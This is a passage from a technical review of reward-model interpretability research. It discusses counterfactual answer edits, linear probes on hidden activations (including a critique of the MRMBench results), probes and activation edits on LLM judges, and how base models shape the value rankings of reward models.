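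Xu and colleagues then tested whether the models could still pick good solutions. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, the scoring model chose one, and the team recorded how often the chosen solution was right, averaged over four sets of problems:

| What the scoring model saw | Skywork process model, best of 16 | Llama outcome model, best of 8 | Llama process model, best of 8 |
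|---|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| No question | 66.1% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| No first half of the steps | 65.5% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| No second half of the steps | 64.6% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Question from another problem | 65.4% | 24.0% | 23.2% |
| No scoring model used | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that these models rely on the structure of the solution and make little use of the question. The Skywork column supports this. Choosing with the full input adds 2.1 points over no selection. Removing the question reduces that gain to 1.7 points, while removing the second half of the steps reduces it to 0.2.

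The Llama outcome model fits less well, since it lost 3.0 points when the question was removed, the same as when the first half of the steps was removed and slightly more than when the second half was. Both Llama models did worse than no selection when given the wrong question, so they evidently use the question when it is there. They may still work without it because a worked solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem and states the quantity to be found.

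The effect of missing steps is limited evidence that the models learned a criterion of completeness. The evidence would be stronger if Xu and colleagues had reported that incomplete solutions scored lower, but their main measure is the absolute change in score, which is the same for a rise and a fall. Cutting the second half of a solution also usually removes the final answer, and a model trained to predict correctness would depend on that answer whether or not it had learned a criterion of completeness.

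Completeness depends on what the prompt requires, so a model needs the prompt to judge it. If a model ranks solutions in nearly the same order without the question, its ranking probably depends on what full solutions usually look like, with a set-up, a series of steps and a result. This pattern correlates with completeness in mathematics, where most solutions have this form, but it would not show that an answer addressed only half of a two-part question.

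Reward models trained on preferences do use the question, at least to judge whether an answer is relevant. Each item in another part of RewardBench 2 has one answer to the user's question and three answers to slightly different questions. For instance, when a user asks for the arguments for and against dropping the atomic bomb in 1945, one wrong answer discusses the environmental effects. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 98.4% on these items. A model that ignored the question would score about 25%, unless the style of the answers revealed which one was correct. Sensitivity to relevance is necessary for judging completeness but not sufficient.

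A cleaner test of completeness would change the prompt and keep the answers fixed. For example, one answer could give the area of a field and another the area and the perimeter. The reward model would score both answers under a prompt that asks for the area, then under one that asks for the area and the perimeter. If the model rewards completeness, it should favour the fuller answer by a wider margin under the second prompt. Length and formatting can't explain the wider margin, because neither answer has changed.

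### Training against surface shortcuts

Edits can also help train a reward model. Liu and colleagues' method, DynaCF, uses them to find training pairs in which the current model prefers the winning answer largely because of its style. The method applies fixed rules to make several plainer versions of each winning answer, by removing headings and bullet points, cutting repetition or toning down confident phrases. During training, the model scores these versions against the losing answer.

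If the winner's lead changes a lot, the pair gets less weight. Suppose removing the formatting cuts the lead from 1.5 to 0.9. The change is 0.6, so the pair counts 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 times as much in the Bradley–Terry loss. The formula adds a penalty when the plainer version loses, and no pair's weight falls below 0.1. The method doesn't train on the edited answers themselves. When Liu and colleagues also trained on them, the results were slightly worse.

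On RM-Bench's Hard pairs, DynaCF raised the Qwen3-4B model's score from 41.3% to 50.0% and the Qwen3-8B model's from 49.8% to 54.4%. Scores on Easy pairs hardly changed. Scores on Normal pairs, where style can't help, rose by 3.8 and 1.4 points, which suggests that the models became somewhat more sensitive to content, not just less sensitive to style. On RewardBench 2 as a whole, the smaller model gained 2.6 points and the larger one 0.1. Liu and colleagues don't report separate results for the benchmark's factuality questions, so any gain in judging factual accuracy is unknown.

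These are real improvements, but the smaller model has only gone from worse than chance to chance on Hard pairs. When Liu and colleagues measured sensitivity only once, before training, and kept the resulting weights throughout, the score on Hard pairs fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. They think early measurements single out the wrong pairs because the model hasn't formed the shortcuts yet.

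### When an edit changes more than one quality

These experiments assume that an edit changes only the quality it is meant to change. When a language model makes the edit, it usually changes other qualities too. An answer with a new error may also be longer, vaguer or less fluent than the original, and any of these differences could lower its score.

In the dog-fight example, GPT-4o improved the rejected answer separately for appropriateness, correctness, harmlessness, neutrality and relevance. All five rewrites argued against betting on dog fights, and the reward model scored each one higher than the original. A table of sensitivities would show the reward model responding to five attributes, when the rewrites all made the same change. GPT-4o's prompt makes this more likely, because the instructions are to make the answer better or worse than the other answer in the pair as well as to change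 the named attribute.

One way to see how much the rewriting itself contributes is to compare it with rewriting that has no target. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o make 15 random changes to each answer. The table gives the share of pairs in which at least one of the 15 versions flipped the preference:

| Dataset | Preferred answer, targeted edits | Preferred answer, random edits | Rejected answer, targeted edits | Rejected answer, random edits |
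|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers | 76% | 64% | 85% | 38% |
| Helpful answers | 81% | 84% | 98% | 23% |
| HelpSteer2 | 83% | 86% | 39% | 5% |

The targeted edits had a far larger effect than the random ones on rejected answers, but about the same effect on preferred answers. The random edits changed the meaning more, which may partly explain their success, but a good answer is clearly easy to spoil. If a preference flips after GPT-4o makes the preferred answer less correct, that alone is poor evidence that the reward model responded to the error.

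Researchers have tried several controls, the simplest of which is to keep the edits small. To do this, Jiang and colleagues told GPT-4o to work around particular words. With that instruction, all 15 rewrites of at least one answer flipped the preference in 26% of pairs from the helpfulness data, which made every attribute look decisive. Without it, this happened in 87% of pairs. Even with the instruction, the rewrites of short answers were far from minimal.

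Liu and colleagues use rules that make predictable changes to an answer, rather than rewriting it freely. A program then rejects any version that shares too few words with the original. At least 55% must match for ordinary text, 75% for code and 85% for mathematics, and code and mathematics must also keep all their numbers. These checks catch badly damaged text, but word overlap is a crude measure of shared meaning. Changing "cellular respiration" to "photosynthesis" in the mitochondria answer would pass easily, while an accurate paraphrase might fail.

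Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their edits sometimes remove useful information. In DynaCF, such a mistake also affects training. If a rule deletes a detail that the user needed, the winner's lead should fall, but the method treats the fall as a sign of a shortcut and gives the pair less weight, which could reduce the influence of examples that teach completeness.

Pathmanathan and Huang instead asked two language models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, whether each rewritten answer still belonged to its original class. This check guards against edits that turn a good answer into a bad one, but it doesn't show that only one quality changed. A harmless answer can become longer and clumsier and still be harmless.

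Another control is to have a language model turn a true answer into a false one, then turn the false one back into a true one. Comparing the false version with the restored version is fairer than comparing it with the original, because both versions have the rewriter's habits of phrasing. This cancels only the changes that both rewrites make. If the rewriter always hedges more when it writes something false, the comparison can't separate the effect of the hedging from the effect of the error. Another option is to leave the text unchanged and remove style features inside the network, but this requires finding features that represent only style.

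## Probing hidden layers for named criteria

Editing an answer shows whether the score responds to a quality, but it doesn't examine the reward model's internals. Probing tests whether that quality can be decoded from the model's hidden layers.

### How to train a probe on a frozen model

To train a correctness probe, a researcher needs answers that people have already rated for correctness, and the reward model's top-layer activations h for each one. The probe is a grid of weights W with one column per label, and it predicts

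P(label) = softmax(h · W)

where softmax converts the column totals into probabilities that add up to 1. Training leaves the reward model frozen and adjusts only W, to raise the probability of the label that people gave. If h has 4,096 numbers and there are two labels, the probe has 8,192 weights.

The reward model's own output, r = h · w, has the same form as a linear probe with a single column of weights. Researchers keep probes simple because a large network trained on h might itself compute whether an answer was correct, whereas a linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in h.

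A probe for a named criterion can score well by detecting length or formatting, by always predicting the most common label, or by detecting another quality that correlates with that criterion.

### MRMBench

Huo and colleagues trained probes of this kind on 35 models, including six baselines with no reward-model training, and named the benchmark MRMBench. It covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, which grades each answer's harm from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). For the other five qualities, the team cites HelpSteer, in which people rated answers from 0 to 4. Each probe trains on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 answers. The test sets contain 1,000 answers for harmlessness and 1,038 for each other quality.

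The easy version of MRMBench merges the ratings into two labels and the hard version into three. For correctness, the easy version counts ratings of 0 to 2 as incorrect and 3 or 4 as correct, while the hard version separates 3 from 4. Only a 4 rules out missing necessary details, so the hard version of correctness partly tests completeness, which the benchmark does not label separately.

The table gives percent accuracies on the easy version for three reward models and a baseline of similar size for each. The last row is inferred, and gives the scores a probe would probably get by predicting the same label for every answer.

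| Model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 91.1 | 82.2 | 79.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct (baseline) | 80.4 | 66.3 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 89.1 | 79.1 | 75.2 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 67.3 | 70.9 | 74.5 | 72.6 | 90.9 | 81.2 | 76.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (baseline) | 68.6 | 60.0 | 62.5 | 63.2 | 85.2 | 72.0 | 68.5 |
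| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 | 74.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B (baseline) | 68.7 | 60.1 | 58.8 | 64.9 | 88.4 | 74.2 | 69.2 |
| One label for every answer (inferred) | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.6 | 90.9 | 82.2 | 74.4 |

Training on preferences seems to make most of these qualities easier to read. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B beats its baseline on all six qualities, and RM-Mistral-7B beats the Mistral baseline by 12 points on correctness. The exception is harmlessness, where RM-Gemma-2B scores 14 points below the Gemma baseline. Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models effectively capture human preferences in their representations, although no model does well on every quality. They group the baselines by size and don't show that each reward model was trained from the baseline it is compared with, so some of these gaps may reflect different starting models.

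### What a constant guess would score

The last row of the table undermines much of that reading. RM-Gemma-2B and a 3-billion-parameter reward model built on OpenLLaMA have the same six scores to within 0.2 points. UltraRM-13B's row contains the same six numbers, with five apparently printed in the wrong columns. Probes on three different networks are very unlikely to have such similar scores unless each predicted a single label nearly every time.

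Results from the hard version support this explanation. For helpfulness and coherence, the most common label covers the same answers in both versions, and the scores 71.7 and 72.6 appear again in the hard version for several models. Huo and colleagues publish label counts only for the training sets, so readers cannot confirm this inference from the paper alone. They merged ratings partly to even out the labels, but 87% of the training answers still have the same label for complexity in the easy version, as do 75% for verbosity.

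If the inference is right, a constant guess averages 74.4% across the six qualities. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B's lead over the constant guess comes almost entirely from harmlessness, where it scores 90.9% against 54.5%. On the other five qualities it averages 77.4%, one point below the constant guess on those five. RM-Mistral-7B's score for correctness exactly matches the constant guess. Its 12-point lead over the baseline may therefore only mean that its probe labeled nearly every answer correct, while the baseline's probe labeled some correct and some incorrect and was often wrong. Only two of the 35 models score above 74.5% on easy correctness, at 75.6% and 77.2%.

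Coherence scores hardly fall from the easy version to the hard one. Huo and colleagues attribute this to reward models already judging coherence well, but constant guessing could also explain it, because predicting "coherent" every time would score 72.6% in both versions.

The activations may still contain the information despite these results. Suppose 82% of answers are not verbose, and a probe ranks answers by verbosity fairly well but never gives any answer more than a 50% probability of being verbose. It will label every answer "succinct" and score 82%, the same as a probe that has learned nothing. Test sets with equal numbers of each label would avoid this problem, as would measuring how well the probe ranks answers.

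Some probes also seem to have trained badly. RM-Mistral-7B scores 67.3% on easy harmlessness but 79.3% on hard harmlessness, where the probe must also distinguish minor from severe harm. Merging the hard probe's two harmful labels would give at least 79.3% on the easy task, so the easy score understates how much information about harm the activations contain. RM-Gemma-2B's low harmlessness score may have the same cause, so it is weak evidence that training on preferences removed something the base model had.

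The results for hard correctness are somewhat better evidence that reward models carry information about that criterion. Three reward models scored 47.0% or 47.1%, which is probably the score for always guessing the same answer. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 51.5%, its baseline scored 46.5%, and the best of all 35 models scored 52.3%. With 1,038 test answers, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so a lead of 4 or 5 points is unlikely to be chance, but it is small.

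Ordinary language models also carry information about correctness, so a successful correctness probe on a reward model would not show that it learned correctness from preferences. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) averaged LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations over each of its solutions to competition mathematics problems, then trained a linear classifier on them to predict whether the solution was right. The classifier was right about 80% of the time at every layer. The model solves roughly half of such problems, so always making the same prediction would be right little more than 50% of the time.

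That classifier might partly detect easy problems instead of good solutions. But Guo and colleagues also trained a linear scorer on the activations from all layers and used it to choose among 16 solutions to each problem. The share of problems solved rose from 47.2% with a single attempt to 59.4%. Since the problem was the same for all 16, the scorer must have picked up something that separates right solutions from wrong ones. Mathematics may be an easier case, because each answer is either right or wrong, whereas choosing between a HelpSteer rating of 2 and 3 takes judgment.

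### Ratings that measure nearly the same thing

A probe that clearly beats a constant guess may still not measure the quality it's named after. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports how closely people's ratings of other qualities track their ratings of helpfulness. It compares its dataset with the original, *HelpSteer*, which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected to record what makes an answer helpful.

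| Quality | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

MRMBench's ratings seem to come from HelpSteer2, although Huo and colleagues cite the original HelpSteer. They report that 8% of answers had a helpfulness rating of 0 and 42% had a 4. Those two groups alone would produce a variance of at least 1.24 around the original dataset's mean, but the variance of helpfulness ratings is only 0.96 in the original, compared with 1.61 in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's validation set also contains exactly 1,038 answers.

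Helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2 have a correlation of 0.943, so helpfulness accounts for 89% of the variance in correctness. A probe that detected only general helpfulness would therefore look like a good correctness probe. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness matters more to helpfulness in HelpSteer2 because nearly all the answers are coherent. The correlation may also arise because annotators who liked an answer rated it higher on both scales.

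Researchers could separate correctness from helpfulness by testing probes on answers where the two ratings disagree, such as an accurate reply to a question the user didn't ask. If a correctness probe still followed the correctness ratings on these answers, it would be detecting more than helpfulness. But such answers are scarce when the ratings correlate this strongly, so a test set of 1,038 probably contains few.

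Coherence is easier to separate from helpfulness, but its ratings are less reliable. Wang and colleagues found that agreement between annotators was 0.43 for coherence and 0.79 for correctness, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The average coherence rating is 3.64 out of 4, and MRMBench's easy version puts the boundary between 3 and 4, so a probe for that label has to predict whether an annotator found one or two places slightly hard to follow. The HelpSteer2 paper doesn't give a correlation between correctness and coherence, but it must be between 0.18 and 0.76, given how each correlates with helpfulness.

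The same problem affects MRMBench's extension to fairness and ethics. Huo and colleagues had GPT-4o label answers from PKU-SafeRLHF for both, and the best probes scored 82.3% on fairness and 76.3% on ethics. They don't report how the new labels correlate with harmlessness, so the probes may be detecting harm again.

MRMBench scores predict how useful a reward model will be. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models from two language models and five amounts of preference data, and used each one to train a chatbot. The reward models' MRMBench scores correlated at 0.89 with the chatbots' win rates, compared with 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for the original RewardBench. The correlation was also above 0.8 for each individual quality. But more data and a better language model probably improve a reward model in most respects, so the correctness score could predict how correct a chatbot's answers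 are even if its probe measured only overall quality.

### Distance from typical answers

Huo and colleagues also propose a way to identify which quality a reward model relied on for a particular score. For each quality, they group rated answers by label and average h within each group, which gives a centroid for "correct" answers, another for "incorrect" ones, and so on. They then measure the straight-line distance from a new answer's h to every centroid. If the answer lies close to a correctness centroid, they infer that its score relied on correctness. For example, an answer to "How to make a pipe bomb?" lies close to the harmlessness centroids.

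The way a reward model computes its score does not support this inference. The score depends only on the component of h along w, but the distance depends equally on every direction. Suppose h has two numbers and w = (1, 0), so the score equals the first number. Let the centroid be (0, 0) for harmless answers and (0, 10) for correct answers.

| h | Score | Distance to "harmless" | Distance to "correct" | Quality the method names |
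|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2.2 | 9.2 | Harmlessness |
| (2, 9) | 2 | 9.2 | 2.2 | Correctness |

The two answers differ only in their second number, which does not affect the score, yet the method gives a different explanation for each.

Measuring distance only along w would not fix the method. The gap between the "correct" and "incorrect" centroids along w is the average score of the correct answers minus the average score of the incorrect ones. A researcher could calculate that from the scores without looking at any activations, and like any correlation, it would not show that correctness caused the difference.

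The distances probably measure how much an answer resembles the data behind the centroids. The harmlessness centroids come from a safety dataset, where questions about bombs are more typical than in the general chat data behind the other centroids. An experiment by Huo and colleagues supports this. While training a chatbot with a reward model, they skipped every answer that was far from all the centroids. The chatbot's win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% with ordinary training and 54.3% when they skipped the same number of answers at random.

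They then varied the number of groups per quality. The win rate was 63.5% with two groups and 63.0% with one. A single centroid can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so the labels contributed almost nothing to the improvement. The distances seem useful for detecting unfamiliar answers, on which the reward model's scores are less reliable, but they don't identify a criterion.

### Probes for overall preference

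*Opening LLM Judges*, by Mukherjee and Sitaram, includes several controls that MRMBench lacks. The paper's probes predict which of two answers people preferred, so a successful probe recovers overall preference rather than a named criterion such as accuracy. Most of the results come from 50 language models that take both answers as input and output a verdict.

The main test uses the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer in each pair is designed to look better. Mukherjee and Sitaram presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any preference for the first or second position. The judges' verdicts agreed with people's at a rate of only 0.456, although their median agreement was 0.89 on an easier part of the benchmark.

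Without changing the judges, they then took each judge's activations just before it gave its verdict, compressed them to 48 numbers, and trained a linear probe to predict people's choices from those numbers. The probe reached 0.846 on pairs it had not trained on.

A rule that always picks the shorter answer scores 0.799 on these pairs, so the probe might simply have been reading length. Mukherjee and Sitaram used three controls:

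- They predicted the activations from nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, subtracted the predictions, and trained the probe on what was left. It scored 0.686.
- They trained the probe on shuffled labels, with the surface features again removed. It scored 0.507, so the 0.686 is not an accident of fitting many numbers to few examples.
- They selected pairs in which length was balanced. The probe scored 0.684 and the verdicts 0.482.

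A little over half of the probe's advantage over chance remains after the first control, which is good evidence that the activations contain information about people's preferences beyond the measured surface features. But the subtraction removes only the linear effects of those features, so an unmeasured cue could account for part of the remainder. LLMBar tests whether answers follow instructions, and the remaining signal may mostly reflect this. The experiment does not separate instruction-following from accuracy or completeness.

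### Where probing did not help

The advantage depends heavily on the benchmark. The table's second column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only length, and the last two columns compare the judges' verdicts, averaged over both orders, with the probe.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.684 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.456 | 0.846 |
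| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.815 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.697 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.616 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.545 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.608 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.582 | 0.555 |

The probe does much better than the verdicts where length predicts people's choices well. On JudgeBench it adds almost nothing, and on HH-RLHF it does slightly worse. On RewardBench 2, length alone does better than the probe. Mukherjee and Sitaram report a correlation of 0.90 across the eight benchmarks between the accuracy of length alone and the gain from a simpler version of the probe. They conclude that probing helps when surface features distort the verdict. The same pattern would appear if the probe itself relied on length, which is why the controls on LLMBar matter.

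Probes also failed to transfer between benchmarks. Moving a probe from LLMBar to RewardBench 2 without retraining produced a loss of 0.29. When Mukherjee and Sitaram trained on all but one benchmark and tested on the one left out, the probe beat the verdict in only one of eight cases. Pooling the training data across benchmarks in a different way gave a small gain of 0.03. A probe that had found a general quality such as accuracy should transfer better, so these probes seem to depend largely on what separates good answers from bad ones in a particular dataset.

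In two further tests, the judges scored single answers in Indian languages against a rubric. Neither their scores nor the probes' predictions correlated with human scores (all correlations were between −0.06 and 0.02). Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted that probing would give no advantage here, because a judge that sees only one answer can't prefer it to another for its length or position. But each test had only 80 human scores, and the judges may have been bad at the task, so the result only weakly supports their explanation.

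The study also includes nine scalar reward models. Their final scores correlated at only 0.055 with people's choices, while scores read from the best middle layer reached 0.355. This suggests that reward models, too, can lose information about preferences before the output. The evidence is much weaker than for the 50 judges, because Mukherjee and Sitaram describe this result only briefly, without naming the dataset or reporting the surface controls. Picking the best of many layers can also inflate the correlation.

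### Editing the judges' activations

Mukherjee and Sitaram went beyond probing by changing the activations inside 41 judges during a run. In one experiment, they ran a judge on a pair of answers, then on the same pair in the opposite order. They copied the activations at one layer from the second run into the first and checked whether the verdict flipped. In the median judge, copying first flipped the verdict reliably 58% of the way through the network, although the verdict could not be read directly from the activations until 91%. These depths are approximate because each judge was tested at ten depths on 8 to 12 pairs.

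These edits show that the middle layers influence the verdict, but not which quality matters, because the copied activations carry everything that differs between the two runs, including the order of the answers.

Other edits targeted surface features. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the text, reduced the judges' preference for answers in one position by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. The researchers also found and removed a direction in the activations that tracked answer length. Their measure of length bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, so the judges went from favouring longer answers to slightly favouring shorter ones. These edits give much stronger evidence of influence than a probe can, but they concern length and position, not accuracy or completeness.

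Mukherjee and Sitaram leave open whether the judges used the signal that the preference probes recovered, but one of their results suggests that the judges made little use of it. Removing length bias did not change how often the judges agreed with people. If the bias had only been masking a sound judgment of quality, removing it should have increased agreement.

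## Which criteria come from the preferences and which from the base model

A reward model starts out as a language model, which may already represent qualities such as truth, detail and tone. A criterion found in the reward model may therefore have been present before preference training.

Preference training could affect a quality in three ways:

- It could create a representation of the quality that the base model lacked.
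- It could reweight a representation that the base model already had, so that the quality counts for more or less in the score.
- It could leave the representation alone, so that any influence the quality has on the score is inherited.

To tell which criteria come from the preferences and which from the base model, researchers can compare a reward model with its base model or train several base models on the same preferences. The most thorough work of this kind concerns values such as freedom and love rather than accuracy or completeness.

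### Ranking every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked every one-token answer by score. Tokens are the units in which language models read text, such as short words, parts of longer words, pieces of computer code and emoji. The team could score them all because models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens and models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000.

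One developer trained two of the ten models, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama, on the same preferences. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love" (4.56 for "LOVE"), along with "felicity", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own). The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest at 3.36, ahead of "LOVE" at 3.25, and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly.

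The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs, words for violence and "Hitler", while the Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code such as ".assertFalse". Both models also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear more often in rejected answers, which would make this a bias learned from the preferences, but they didn't test that explanation.

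Changing "greatest" to "worst" only partly reversed the rankings. Negative words scored higher, but many tokens scored badly under both prompts, and a few, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well under both. The scores therefore reflect at least two things: whether the word answers the question and whether it is acceptable as an answer to any question. Under "greatest", eight of the ten models distinguished degrees of positivity more sharply than degrees of negativity. Under "worst", the reverse was true on average, though only five models showed it.

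The team also compared the models with people, using a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. On average, two reward models put a pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, while a reward model and the website's users agreed about 65% of the time. Users ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank among the models was 320th. The users were volunteers who also saw pictures, so some disagreement was inevitable.

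It is unclear from the ten models how much of their disagreement comes from the base model. Models with the same base ranked tokens more similarly, but so did models with nearby places on the RewardBench leaderboard, and leaderboard place explained far more of the similarity in a regression that included both. Three of the four Gemma-based models were in the leaderboard's top five, so the two explanations are hard to separate without training new models.

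### Agency and communion

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the same ten models with a more precise measure. The team used a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two broad dimensions of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success", "skills" and "capability", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". The team scored 263 words from the dictionary under 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

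Under the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were of medium size, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, communion words still outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens in both groups. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

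The pattern reversed under the negative prompts. A model that scored agency words highly only because they were familiar would have done so under both kinds of prompt. A second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns, gave less clear results. Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher under positive prompts and lower under negative ones, as expected. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity had the same direction under both, so they may have more to do with the words than with the values.

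### A reward computed from two language models

If the base models caused these differences, the differences should already be present in them. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 of the dictionary's nouns as answers. They found the same split between agency and communion in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

They also turned the difference between two language models into a reward. When developers train a chatbot against a reward model, they usually penalise it for moving too far from its starting point. The ideal result of that training is

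π₂(y | x) = π₁(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/k) / Z(x)

where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of answer y to prompt x before and after training, r is the reward, k sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = k · log [π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)] + c(x)

where c(x) depends only on the prompt. This works for any two language models that give every answer some probability. One can therefore calculate the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, although nobody trained one from the other.

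The raw formula has a practical problem, which the invented probabilities below illustrate (with k = 1 and c = 0):

| Answer | Probability in Gemma | Probability in Llama | Log ratio | Weighted log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| Love | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.92 | −0.32 |
| Stray code fragment | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 6.91 | 0.000000003 |

The code fragment gets the highest reward, although neither model would produce it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the last column. To check this measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty", and compared it with the original. On prompts held out from training, those ten words were the ten highest-scoring tokens.

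In the real comparison between Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest of the 85,517 shared tokens, at 0.50. "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39, just above a formatting mark. The team repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of a Llama model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma model (2 to 27 billion). "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap generally grew with model size.

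Calling this quantity a reward can mislead, because it measures how two language models differ in what they are likely to write. A reward model built from a language model may give a low score to an answer that the language model is likely to write. Testing whether the difference carries over into reward models requires training some.

### The same preferences on different base models

Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs, settings and Bradley–Terry loss for both. One set of runs used about 77,000 pairs from Skywork. Others used 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback.

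The team saved the Skywork models every 1,000 training steps. At the first save, the Llama-based model ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based model did, and communion words lower. As training went on, "families" and "marriages" rose in the Llama-based model's ranking, and "choice" rose in the Gemma-based model's. The gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing before it had closed.

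The two data sources gave similar results. With either, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to remove most of the difference between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion words more strongly than the Gemma-based ones, and still differed from the Llama-based ones after 106,000 pairs. On the Skywork data, that gap didn't narrow at all. A published pair of Llama- and Gemma-based models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their developer had used a training method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases.

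These runs are good evidence that the base model affects the scores, since little else differed. They probably don't give a reliable estimate of how much data it takes to override the base model's influence, because the team used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Full training might change the model more.

A reward model inherits the activations h from its base model, but its final weights w are new. The first checkpoint came after 16,000 pairs, so it already reflects a good deal of preference training. A quality that the base model represents on a larger scale may get more of the credit, as in the earlier example with the weight penalty, but Christian and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

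For values, then, reweighting is the best-supported of the three possibilities. The base models already treated agency and communion words differently, and preference training then changed the rankings. This conclusion rests on scores and probabilities, however, and nobody has yet traced the two values through the layers of these models.

### From one word to a full answer

Researchers can test every one-word answer, but these tests may exaggerate the base model's influence on ordinary judgments. Few labellers ever compare "freedom" with "love" as the greatest thing in the world, so the training pairs provide little evidence about which should score higher, and the model relies on associations from pretraining. Many more pairs show whether labellers prefer a correct explanation to a wrong one.

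One-word answers also can't be meaningfully complete or incomplete, and "the greatest thing ever" has no accurate answer. The dictionary lists "accuracy" as an agency word, and the Llama-based model's ranking of it fell during training. That drop doesn't show whether the model rewards accurate answers, because it only reflects how the model ranks the word itself as an answer.

Longer answers provide some evidence. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues searched for them with an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. For the small Gemma-based model, one of the highest-scoring answers it found to "What is the best thing ever?" included the words "authentic Love" and ended with "Cheers friend!" This resembles the one-word results, but most of the answers were ungrammatical strings that no chatbot would write, and the team didn't use them to compare Llama with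 Gemma.

### Accuracy and completeness

Some representation of truth exists before preference training. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed a direction for truth by subtracting a language model's average activations on false statements from its average activations on true ones. They did this for pretrained Llama and Mistral models and for versions trained further to follow instructions. The directions were highly similar, and the pretrained model's direction could also be used to change the later model's judgments of truth. But the direction for refusing harmful requests differed between the two versions, so later training can change some representations while leaving others nearly intact.

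The statements were simple ones, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and none of the models was a reward model. But the result makes it unlikely that reward models have to learn from comparisons how to represent truth. The comparisons may still determine how much it counts, and the RewardBench 2 experiments by Malik and colleagues suggest that they do. The table gives percent scores for reward models trained from three base models on two sets of preferences:

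| Base model | Factuality, Tulu data | Factuality, Skywork data | Mathematics, Tulu data | Mathematics, Skywork data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (before preference training) | 74.3 | 62.9 | 62.3 | 60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 75.4 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 66.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 69.1 | 60.6 | 64.5 | 71.6 |

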